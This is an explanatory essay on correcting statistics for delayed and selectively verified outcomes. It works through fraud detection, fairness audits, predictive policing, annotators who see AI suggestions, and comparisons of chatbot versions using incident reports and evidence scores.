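Suppose there are 50 minor and 50 severe incidents, and a detector catches 90% of the minor ones and 50% of the severe ones, or 70% overall. After a month, the authority has confirmed 40 minor incidents and 20 severe ones, perhaps because severe cases need longer investigations or because companies have reasons to report them late. Of these 60 confirmed incidents, the detector caught 36 minor and 10 severe ones, or 77%. A single completion factor of 100/60 corrects the number of incidents but leaves the detection rate at 77%. Separate factors of 1.25 for minor and 2.5 for severe incidents give the correct rate of 70%, calculated as (36 × 1.25 + 10 × 2.5)/100.

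The delay can also depend on the outcome, as it does for some forecasting questions. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) points out that banks learn about fraudulent card payments quickly but confirm most genuine ones only after a fixed period, so fraud makes up a much larger share of the labels received so far than of all payments.

A system's own alerts can speed up confirmation too. If a bank's software catches 60 of 100 frauds, investigators may confirm those within a day, while the other 40 come to light only as customers check their statements. If half of the 40 have been reported after a week, the software's detection rate appears to be 60/80, or 75%. It falls to 60% once all the reports are in. A bank that always looks only at the latest week would keep overestimating the rate.

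### Late data in a fairness audit

Sometimes the outcome arrives on time but information about the person is late. Fairness audits compare outcomes between groups, such as races, so auditors need to know each person's group. In *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, Gosciak, Balagopalan and colleagues (2025) measured how much delays in recording race distort these comparisons in health care, using the records of 5.3 million adults from more than 1,000 primary care practices across all 50 US states. The database keeps every dated update, so the team could reconstruct the data an auditor would have had on any past date.

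For 73% of patients, the database received their race later than it could have, and for over half of patients the delay was at least 60 days. Patients with delays were older, visited doctors more often, had more illnesses, and were more likely to be White and less likely to be Hispanic.

The team then simulated an audit of the first quarter of 2018, covering 1.8 million patients and six health outcomes. Just after the quarter ended, the database contained the race of only 59% of these patients, and the audit had to leave out the rest. The team repeated the calculation as more records arrived, keeping the health data fixed so that only the added race data could change the results. The table shows the first audit's average error, in percentage points, for the share of each group with a given outcome and for the gaps between pairs of groups.

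| Outcome | Error in a group's share | Error in the gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Hypertension | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Depression | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Depression screening | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Electrocardiogram | 3.86 | 2.06 |
| Blood sugar test (HbA1c) | 4.78 | 1.34 |

Nearly all the early shares were too low because the missing patients were less healthy. The gaps between groups had smaller errors because errors in the same direction partly cancel. For the blood sugar test, the early figures were 5.3 points too low for both Black and White patients, so the gap between them hardly changed. For electrocardiograms, the early figure was 5.0 points too low for Asian and Pacific Islander patients but 1.1 points too low for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, so the gap between them was wrong by 3.9 points.

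The errors were larger in smaller areas. In Arkansas, the first audit found almost no difference in hypertension between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients, but the later data showed a gap of more than 5 points. At individual practices, 13% of the estimates were wrong by more than 10 points. Waiting three years would have given an auditor almost complete data, but a practice that was treating patients unequally in 2018 would have had no warning until 2021.

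Gosciak and colleagues also filled in the missing data with a common method that estimates the probability of each race from a person's first name, surname and address. Each patient then counted toward every group in proportion to these probabilities. This reduced the average error in the groups' shares for all six outcomes, but significantly improved the accuracy of the gaps between groups for only three. The estimates were often too high for minority groups.

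One likely reason is that the method mixes the groups. Suppose two groups of equal size have true rates of 20% and 40%, and the method gives each person a 70% probability of belonging to the right group. The estimated rates are 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 40% = 26% and 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 20% = 34%, so a gap of 20 points shrinks to 8. The method corrects the overall estimate by returning the sicker patients to the audit, but it can't assign them to groups accurately enough to measure the differences between groups.

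The study examined medical care rather than the predictions of an AI system, and it excluded the patients whose race never entered the database, about 11%. But an audit of an AI system that uses the same records would have to exclude the same patients.

### How alerts become the next labels

Selective verification does more damage when a system learns from the results. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe how this happens in a system modeled on one that a payment company uses:

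1. A classifier gives each authorized payment a probability of fraud.
2. Investigators receive the riskiest payments, as many as they have time to check. They can see the scores.
3. They call the cardholders, label the payments as genuine or fraudulent, and usually check other recent payments on the same cards.
4. The company retrains the classifier, typically at the end of the day, and the new labels help to determine the next day's alerts.
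5. If a cardholder has not disputed an unchecked payment after a period such as a month, the system labels it genuine.

The last step turns some of the classifier's mistakes into training data. Suppose fraudsters start making 100 small payments a month that the classifier does not flag, and cardholders notice only 10. The other 90 enter the training data as genuine, so the next classifier learns that such payments are usually genuine and does not flag them either. Solozobov notes that fraudsters imitate the statistical profile of legitimate payments, so these mistakes are unlikely to be random.

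Dal Pozzolo and colleagues found importance weighting ineffective here. They got better results by training one classifier on the investigators' labels and another on the slower labels, then averaging the two. This method still cannot reveal a fraud that neither an investigator nor a cardholder noticed.

Predictive policing software has a similar loop, because police officers find more crime where the software sends them. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analyzed a simple model with one officer and two districts. Each day the officer visits a district with a probability equal to its share of all recorded crimes, and any crime the officer discovers goes into the record. If the districts have *n*_A and *n*_B recorded crimes, and a visit uncovers a crime with probability *λ*_A or *λ*_B, the chance that the next recorded crime is in district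 A is:

*n*_A*λ*_A / (*n*_A*λ*_A + *n*_B*λ*_B)

This probability depends on the record as well as on the true crime rates, so an early lead tends to persist. If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, the officer eventually spends nearly all their time in B. If the rates are equal, the long-run split depends on the initial records and on chance, and the software never detects that the districts are the same. Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop but don't remove it.

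Ensign and colleagues correct the record by discarding some of the crimes that officers discover. If patrols go to district A 90% of the time and district B 10% of the time, the software discards 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. If the districts have equal crime rates, they then add crimes to the record at the same speed. In simulations based on drug crime in Oakland, one of two districts should have received 57% of the patrols. The uncorrected model sent it 100%, and the corrected model settled near 57%.

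This correction assumes that police find crime equally easily in both districts and make at least some visits to each. Fraud investigators check only the payments at the top of their list, so an ordinary payment has almost no chance of being checked, and reweighting cannot correct for that.

### Reviewers who see the AI's verdict

The system's output on a case may also influence the people who confirm it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on this with 410 paid annotators. In the main part, annotators read 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines in New York and decided which of 20 themes each one contained. Some worked alone, and others saw suggestions from a language model. Five people judged each excerpt, and a theme counted as present if at least three chose it.

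The researchers then scored the models against these human labels using the F1 score, which combines precision and the detection rate and is 1 for a perfect model. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama, an open model from Meta, went from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference. The suggestions also changed what a reader would conclude about the speakers, because the number of excerpts labeled as showing someone basing a vaccine decision on data rose from 4 to 19.

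Seeing a system's output may influence even experts' judgments. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' agreement with a language model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they could see its suggestions.

Some of the increase could be real improvement, since a suggestion can help a reader notice something they missed. Neither experiment can rule this out, because the tasks required interpretation and had no independent right answer. The effect is probably smaller when an official relies on a laboratory test than when a caseworker weighs up a file, because the test leaves less to interpretation. The fraud investigators are in between, because they see the score but also call the cardholder.

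Even a moderate influence on reviewers would distort the chatbot monitor's figures. Suppose that reviewers who see the flags wrongly confirm 60 of the 240 harmless conversations that were flagged. The monitor's measured precision rises from 20% to 40% (120/300), and the 60 errors become training labels. If the reviewers also know which conversations the monitor passed, and overlook half of the harmful ones in a random audit, the estimated number of missed cases falls from 40 to 20. The corrected detection rate is then 86% (120/140), even though the audit sample was random. Hiding the monitor's verdicts from reviewers without auditing any unflagged conversations would leave the measured rate at 100%, so the company needs both remedies to get the correct rate of 60%.

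### What the remedies cost

Random audits take time from cases that are more likely to matter. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expect fraud investigators to ignore requests to check ordinary payments. If investigators check 100 cards a day and 40% turn out to be fraudulent, replacing ten of those checks with random ones means missing about four frauds a day. About 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, so the ten random checks would find about one fraud every 50 days.

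Tax authorities accept this drawback because they need to know how much tax people fail to pay. The US Internal Revenue Service selects about 15,000 tax returns a year at random for detailed audits, separately from those it picks as suspicious. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used the random audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate other ways of choosing 600 returns a year. Its mixed method gives riskier returns a higher chance of selection, then weights each result by the inverse of that chance.

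| Selection method | Extra tax found | Average error of the estimate for all taxpayers | Spread of the estimate | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted amount | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Mixed | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

The mixed method lost only about 5% of the revenue and removed almost all the bias. But its estimates varied twice as much between simulations as those from a purely random sample, so any single estimate could be far off. An agency that needs a reliable figure every year would have to accept less revenue or do more audits. Random audits also burden honest people, and more than half of those audits found practically nothing.

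Blind review can be less burdensome. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to look for fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, a welfare benefit. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, staff receive a mixture of high-risk requests and randomly selected ones. The staff see no risk score and do not know that a model referred the case. The high-risk requests turn out to be fraudulent about three times as often as the random ones. Legitimate applicants whom the model flags typically wait one day longer for their money.

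Reviewers may also lose useful information if they can't see why a system flagged a case. They could record their own judgment first, then see the system's reasons and record any change. This needn't take longer, since the annotators in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment were no faster with suggestions than without.

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the British system, treats a request as confirmed fraud if staff refuse it, so a wrong refusal counts as a success for the model. It found that the model flagged foreign nationals more often than British ones, although staff refused similar shares of both groups' flagged requests. For some age groups, the model flagged more requests but staff refused a smaller share of them. These comparisons cover only flagged requests, so they can't show whose fraud the model misses. The random group could help show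 this, but fraud may be too rare for the group to contain enough cases. Staff refuse about 2,300 flagged requests a year, less than 0.2% of all advances, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* DWP does not publish the number of random referrals.

Recording why each case came up for review takes almost no effort. A single field with values such as "alert", "complaint" or "random audit" would let the chatbot company separate the 100 complaints from its random sample and avoid the false estimate of 3%. For random selections, the field should also contain the probability of selection, which determines the weight for each case. The field adds no information about cases that nobody reviewed, and it can undermine blind review if reviewers see it. The software should therefore store the reason when it selects the case and hide it until the reviewer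 has decided.

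## Applying delay corrections to the oversight of deployed models

When a company replaces one version of a chatbot with another, the company and its regulator need to know whether the new version causes fewer harms. Suppose the two versions are equally safe, with each causing 10 incidents per million sessions, and each served a million sessions in its first month. Institutions confirm 30% of the incidents within a month of the harm and 90% within twelve months.

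When the old version's sessions are a year old and the new version's are a month old, the record contains nine confirmed incidents for the old version and three for the new one, so the new version wrongly appears to have cut harm by two-thirds. A larger sample would make this mistake more convincing. With ten million sessions each, the counts would be 90 and 30, and a standard test would put the probability of such a gap arising by chance at less than one in a million.

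### Comparing both versions at the same age

The analyst can remove the gap by giving both versions the same follow-up time. For each version, the analyst uses only sessions that are at least a month old and counts only incidents that an institution confirmed within a month of the harm. Three of the old version's nine incidents meet this condition, so each version has three. The analyst needs to know that the share of incidents confirmed within a month is the same for both versions, but doesn't need to know that it is 30%.

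The record must show when each incident happened and when it was confirmed. If it shows only each incident's current status, the analyst needs a vintage, a copy of the record as it stood when the old version's sessions were a month old. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, report that the AI Incident Database publishes weekly snapshots, which serve this purpose. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, a guide to the US crash data, lists monthly releases from June 2022 to June 2025. It also mentions that a system fault kept a report filed by the robotaxi company Zoox on February 14, 2023, out of the public data until April. Saved releases preserve such gaps, and saving them takes little effort, but it has to be done as each release comes out.

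Delays are more likely to match between two versions of one company's system than between systems from different companies. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that carmakers whose vehicles transmit data learn of more crashes, and sooner, than carmakers that depend on customers' complaints. But an update can change reporting too. If the new chatbot has a button for reporting harm that raises the one-month share from 30% to 45%, the comparison becomes 3 against 4.5, and an equally safe version looks 50% more dangerous. Better automated monitoring could have the same effect. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

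A company can avoid some of these differences by running both versions at once and assigning users to them at random. Both versions are then subject to the same reporting rules and press attention. The company would also have to give both the same reporting button.

Frequent releases limit how long anyone can wait. If the company releases a new version every two months, the one-month comparison is ready just as the next version arrives. By the time a twelve-month comparison is ready, the company has released six more versions.

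However, the short comparison is very imprecise. With three confirmed incidents for each version, the 95% interval for the new version's rate runs from about one eighth to 7.5 times the old version's rate. For an 80% chance of detecting that a new version halved the rate of harm, the company would need about 15 million sessions per version at one month, or 5 million at twelve months.

### What the other corrections need

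The table lists the information each correction requires and whether the people overseeing a system are likely to have it.

| Correction | What it needs | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Equal follow-up | Dates of harm and confirmation; similar delays for both versions | Good if reports include the dates |
| Stored vintages | Dated copies of the whole record | Good from the day someone starts saving them |
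| Completion factors | Share of incidents confirmed at each age | Only for common incidents with a long record |
| Prior-based estimate | Expected rate for the new version | Easy to get, but it assumes part of the answer |
| Weighting by chance of confirmation | That chance for each kind of incident | Only for a few broad kinds |
| Random audit | Session logs and reviewers | Companies have the logs; regulators need access to them |

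Dividing each count by its completion factor gives an estimated final total of 9/0.9 = 10 for the old version and 3/0.3 = 10 for the new one. This method uses all nine of the old version's incidents, so the interval for the ratio narrows to between 0.17 and 4. That interval assumes the 30% and 90% are exact, although the company would have to estimate them from at most a few dozen older incidents.

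In practice, sessions take place every day and have different ages. If *N*(*s*) is the number of sessions that are *s* days old and *c*(*s*) is the share of incidents confirmed by that age, the estimated rate is:

rate = confirmed incidents / Σ *N*(*s*) × *c*(*s*)

A recent session adds less than one to the denominator, because any harm in it would probably not have been recorded yet.

The Bornhuetter-Ferguson method instead adds the expected number of missing incidents to those already on record. If we expect the new version to match the old version's rate of 10 incidents per million sessions, and 70% of incidents are still missing after a month, the estimate for the new version is 3 + 10 × 0.7 = 10. But if the new version really caused 20 incidents per million sessions, six would be on record after a month and the estimate would be 6 + 7 = 13, which hides most of the increase. The method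 is acceptable for deciding how many investigators to hire, but not for deciding whether the new version is worse.

Weighting matters when the versions cause different kinds of harm. Suppose the old version's 10 incidents are 5 privacy leaks, of which institutions confirm 50% within a month, and 5 injuries, of which they confirm 10%. That again gives three confirmed incidents. The new version causes 2 leaks and 8 injuries, so an average of only 1.8 incidents are confirmed within a month. At equal follow-up it looks 40% safer, even though it injures more people. Counting each confirmed leak as 2 and each confirmed injury as 10 gives the correct total of 10 on average. But the estimate is very unstable, since one more confirmed injury would double it. Weights also can't be calculated for a new kind of harm, because it has no past cases.

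A random audit doesn't depend on reports, so it can reveal whether people report one version's harms less often than the other's. But 100,000 random sessions would contain only one incident on average, and reading them would take more than 8,000 hours at five minutes each. Auditors would have to oversample the sessions that a monitor rates as risky. Because they see only the conversation, they can judge that an answer was dangerous but often can't tell whether the user acted on it.

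### Zero confirmed incidents

A company may announce that its new version has had no confirmed incidents. If the expected number is *m*, the probability of seeing none is *e*^(−*m*), which falls to 5% when *m* is 3. This gives the rule of three: after zero incidents in *n* sessions, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*. With incomplete reporting, the limit becomes:

upper limit = 3 / Σ *N*(*s*) × *c*(*s*)

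The table applies it to a million sessions.

| When the company checks | Share of incidents confirmed | Upper limit per million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment for reporting | 100% | 3 |
| Twelve months after the sessions | 90% | 3.3 |
| One month after the sessions | 30% | 10 |
| At the end of the first month of use | 15% on average | 20 |

The last row assumes that confirmations arrive steadily during the first month, so sessions averaging half a month old have half of the 30%. Without the adjustment, the company could say with 95% confidence that its new version causes fewer than 3 incidents per million sessions. With the adjustment, zero incidents after a month is only just enough to suggest that the new version is no worse than the old one. If the share confirmed in a month could be as low as 10% for this version, the upper limit rises to 30 incidents per million sessions, and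 there is no upper limit for a kind of harm that no institution ever confirms.

A count of zero is even less informative about the most serious incidents. Suppose the old version caused one death per million sessions. The probability of no confirmed deaths after a month would be 74% if the new version were equally safe and 55% if it were twice as deadly. To show that the rate is below one per million, the company would need ten million sessions with no confirmed deaths after a month.

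### A score for the quality of the evidence

After a month, most incidents are missing from the record. After a year, the record is nearly complete but describes a version that few people still use. In the April 2026 paper on evidence sufficiency, Solozobov tries to capture this trade-off in a single score for how well the available evidence supports a decision. It combines four dimensions, each between 0 and 1:

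- Completeness (*C*) is the share of the system's decisions that have a confirmed outcome.
- Freshness (*F*) is *e*^(−0.02*t*), where *t* is the age in days of the most recent confirmed cases. It falls to 0.55 after 30 days and 0.05 after 150.
- Reliability (*R*) is how accurately the evidence describes the system. The paper's test uses the system's own F1 score.
- Representativeness (*P*) is how closely current cases resemble those from a reference period.

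For fraud detection, the score is:

*S* = *A* × (0.2*C* + 0.3*F* + 0.3*R* + 0.2*P*)

The gate *A* lowers the score when completeness (*C*) or reliability (*R*) is too low, so that fresh evidence can't make up for missing evidence. It equals min(1, *C*/0.6) × min(1, *R*/*r*), where *r* is a minimum reliability. Evidence is sufficient at a score of 0.8 and insufficient below 0.5.

For the two chatbot versions, completeness could be the share of incidents confirmed. Even with perfect reliability and representativeness, the score would then be below 0.8 at both one month and twelve. It would be 0.36 after one month, because the gate halves it, and 0.68 after twelve, because freshness has fallen almost to zero. The one-month score would still be 0.36 if the new version already had 60 confirmed incidents instead of the expected three, although any sensible company would act on that many. Solozobov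 acknowledges that evidence can be good enough to justify intervening before anyone knows the cause, and leaves the response to a low score to each organization. But a single score can't distinguish evidence that is good enough to justify intervening from evidence that is good enough to identify the cause.

The paper tests the score on 590,540 online card payments made over 182 days, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Solozobov trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days, then simulated late labels and altered the data in three ways over the next five 30-day periods. The experiment tested whether indirect signs, available without labels, would reveal the loss of evidence. The paper proposes seven kinds of sign and tests three: changes in the model's inputs, in its scores and in its confidence.

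| Change to the data | Periods in which the signs revealed it | Estimated score, last period | Actual score, last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.294 | 0.167 |
| Random noise in three inputs | 5 of 5 | 0.105 | 0.121 |
| Noise, and some labels reversed | 5 of 5 | 0.159 | 0.037 |
| Fraud relabeled as genuine, same inputs | 0 of 5 | 0.294 | 0.008 |

The failure in the last row was inevitable, because all three signs depend only on the inputs and the model's response to them, and neither had changed. The signs would also fail for a chatbot whose users ask the usual questions and get worse answers in the same confident tone. The successes are less impressive than they look. Noise lowered the fraud model's F1 score in the last period only from 0.142 to 0.123, so the signs reacted strongly to a change that did little damage. In addition, a period counted as a success if the estimated score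 was at least 0.05 lower than for the unaltered data, a comparison that a real company can't make because it has no unaltered copy of the same month.

The score also mixes the quality of the evidence with the quality of the system, so clear proof that a model performs badly would count as poor evidence. The fraud model was weak, with an F1 score of 0.133 at the start, and Solozobov lowered the minimum reliability from 0.7 to 0.15 to accommodate it. Even if every label had been confirmed immediately, the score would have been only about 0.66.

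Solozobov lists further limits, including the use of a single dataset and artificial changes. Completeness and freshness, which carry half the weight, are the same in the estimated and the actual score, so some of the agreement between the two is built in. The test also doesn't show whether decisions based on the thresholds would have been right.

In a simulation without any change to the data, the score fell below 0.5 after about 32 days. The paper therefore suggests checking true outcomes at least every 30 days, although payment companies often wait 120 to 180 days for complete labels. The 30-day figure depends heavily on the assumed decay rate of 0.02, and halving that rate would double the time freshness takes to fall by the same amount. But the advice to check some cases early is sound, since the last row of the table shows that monitoring the inputs cannot replace it.

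### What an incident report has to record

To compare versions over the same length of follow-up, an analyst needs the date of the harm, the date of the official decision and the exact version in use. The dates when the company learned of the harm and filed its report show where the delay arose. The table compares three forms. The first, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), is a draft. The European Commission invited comments on it until November 7, 2025, in the consultation notice *AI Act* (2025). The second is the US crash report, and the third is a template that Sidhu and colleagues propose for all AI incidents.

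| Information | Draft EU form | US crash report | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of harm | Start and end | Yes, but public data give only the month | Start and end, each marked known, estimated or unknown |
| When the company learned of it | Detection, and awareness that it was reportable | Notice | Detection |
| Date of filing | Yes | Yes, but public data give only the month | Yes, automatic |
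| Date of official decision | No | No | No |
| Version | Software and firmware | Yes, but companies can claim confidentiality | Model version and release date |
| Links between first and later reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total use of the version | No | No | No |

None of the three forms has a field for the date of the official decision, so the authority would have to add it to the record later. The draft EU form lets a provider close a case as "non-reportable" and explain why. This helps analysts distinguish a rejected case from a pending one, but the rejection is the provider's own judgment. The EU also has a separate form for the most powerful general-purpose models, published on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Providers must update these reports every four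 weeks until they resolve the incident, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* suggests that the form lacks a clear field for whether a report is initial, interim or final.

Reports of chatbot harms often omit the model's version. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that most collect only the model's name. Developers said they also need the version, the location and how the user reached the model, such as through a website or another company's product. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) lists no version field for either the AI Incident Database or AIAAIC, a similar public catalog. California's law on frontier models requires its reporting form to include the date of the incident but does not require the version.

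A version number alone may not identify the system involved in a harm, because a company can change a chatbot's safety filters or tool access without renaming the model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) therefore recommends that developers keep a change log for each version. If the log is dated, an investigator who knows when the harm happened can look up what was running at the time.

If the date is unknown too, the analyst can still calculate a range for the ratio of the new version's incident count to the old one's. If each version has 30 confirmed incidents and another 10 could belong to either, the ratio lies between 30/40 (0.75) and 40/30 (1.33). Rough dates cause smaller errors. In the public US crash data, a crash in July with a report in August could have a delay of 1 to 61 days, so analysts can't apply a 30-day limit precisely.

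Changes in reporting rules, such as the property damage threshold in NHTSA's 2025 order, can also look like changes in safety. If such a threshold excluded 40% of incidents, an equally safe new version would seem 40% safer than one released under the old rules. The analyst can apply the new threshold to the old reports if they describe the damage in enough detail. Common standards help only if countries collect the same fields. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes 29 criteria for the OECD, but only seven are mandatory.

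Incident reports don't show total use, because most sessions have no incident. Companies would have to submit a separate table of sessions by version and day, which they can produce from their own logs. They may object that these numbers are commercially sensitive. A regulator could keep them confidential, as California already does with incident reports, according to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Outside researchers could not then check the comparison.

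### Acting early or waiting

Suppose that the new version's first million sessions have led to seven confirmed incidents after a month, when an unchanged rate would have led to three on average. On a date fixed in advance, seven or more would occur by chance about 3% of the time. But a company that checks every day has many chances to raise a false alarm. Solozobov names tests that stay valid under constant checking as the main extension of the evidence score. One such test for a doubled rate uses the likelihood ratio:

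*L* = 2^*k* × *e*^(−*m*)

Here *k* is the number of confirmed incidents and *m* is the number expected by now at the old rate, allowing for delay. If the rate has not changed, the probability that *L* ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. With *m* = 3, seven incidents give *L* = 2⁷ × *e*^(−3) = 6.4, and it would take nine to reach 20 and trigger the alarm.

A company can act before the alarm goes off. Suppose one update in ten doubles the rate of harm and the others leave it unchanged. A ratio of 6.4 raises the probability that this update is bad from 10% to 41%. A bad update causes 10 extra incidents per million sessions, so at a million sessions a month, the company should expect about four extra incidents for each month it waits.

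After a year, the evidence would be much stronger. If the same sessions had by then led to 20 confirmed incidents instead of nine, the probability of a bad update would be over 90%. But a bad version would have caused about 110 extra incidents during the extra eleven months of waiting. Reports from later sessions would shorten the wait but not eliminate it.

Whether 41% is enough to act on depends on the harm and on how easily the company can reverse its decision. For deaths or serious injuries, 41% probably justifies going back to the old version for a few weeks, unless the new one fixed another danger. For minor harms, the company may only need to send fewer users to the new version while reports arrive. A fine or a permanent ban is harder to undo and should require stronger evidence.

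The company can also pay for faster investigations of pending cases. It must then speed up investigations of the old version's cases too, or compare the new version with versions whose cases it investigated equally fast. Otherwise the new version will have more confirmed incidents at one month simply because its cases were investigated faster.

If regulators act on one-month counts, companies benefit from delaying reports until the second month. Regulators can weaken this incentive by measuring delays from the date of notice and repeating each comparison at three and twelve months. A version that looked safe only because its reports were late would no longer look safe in the later comparisons.
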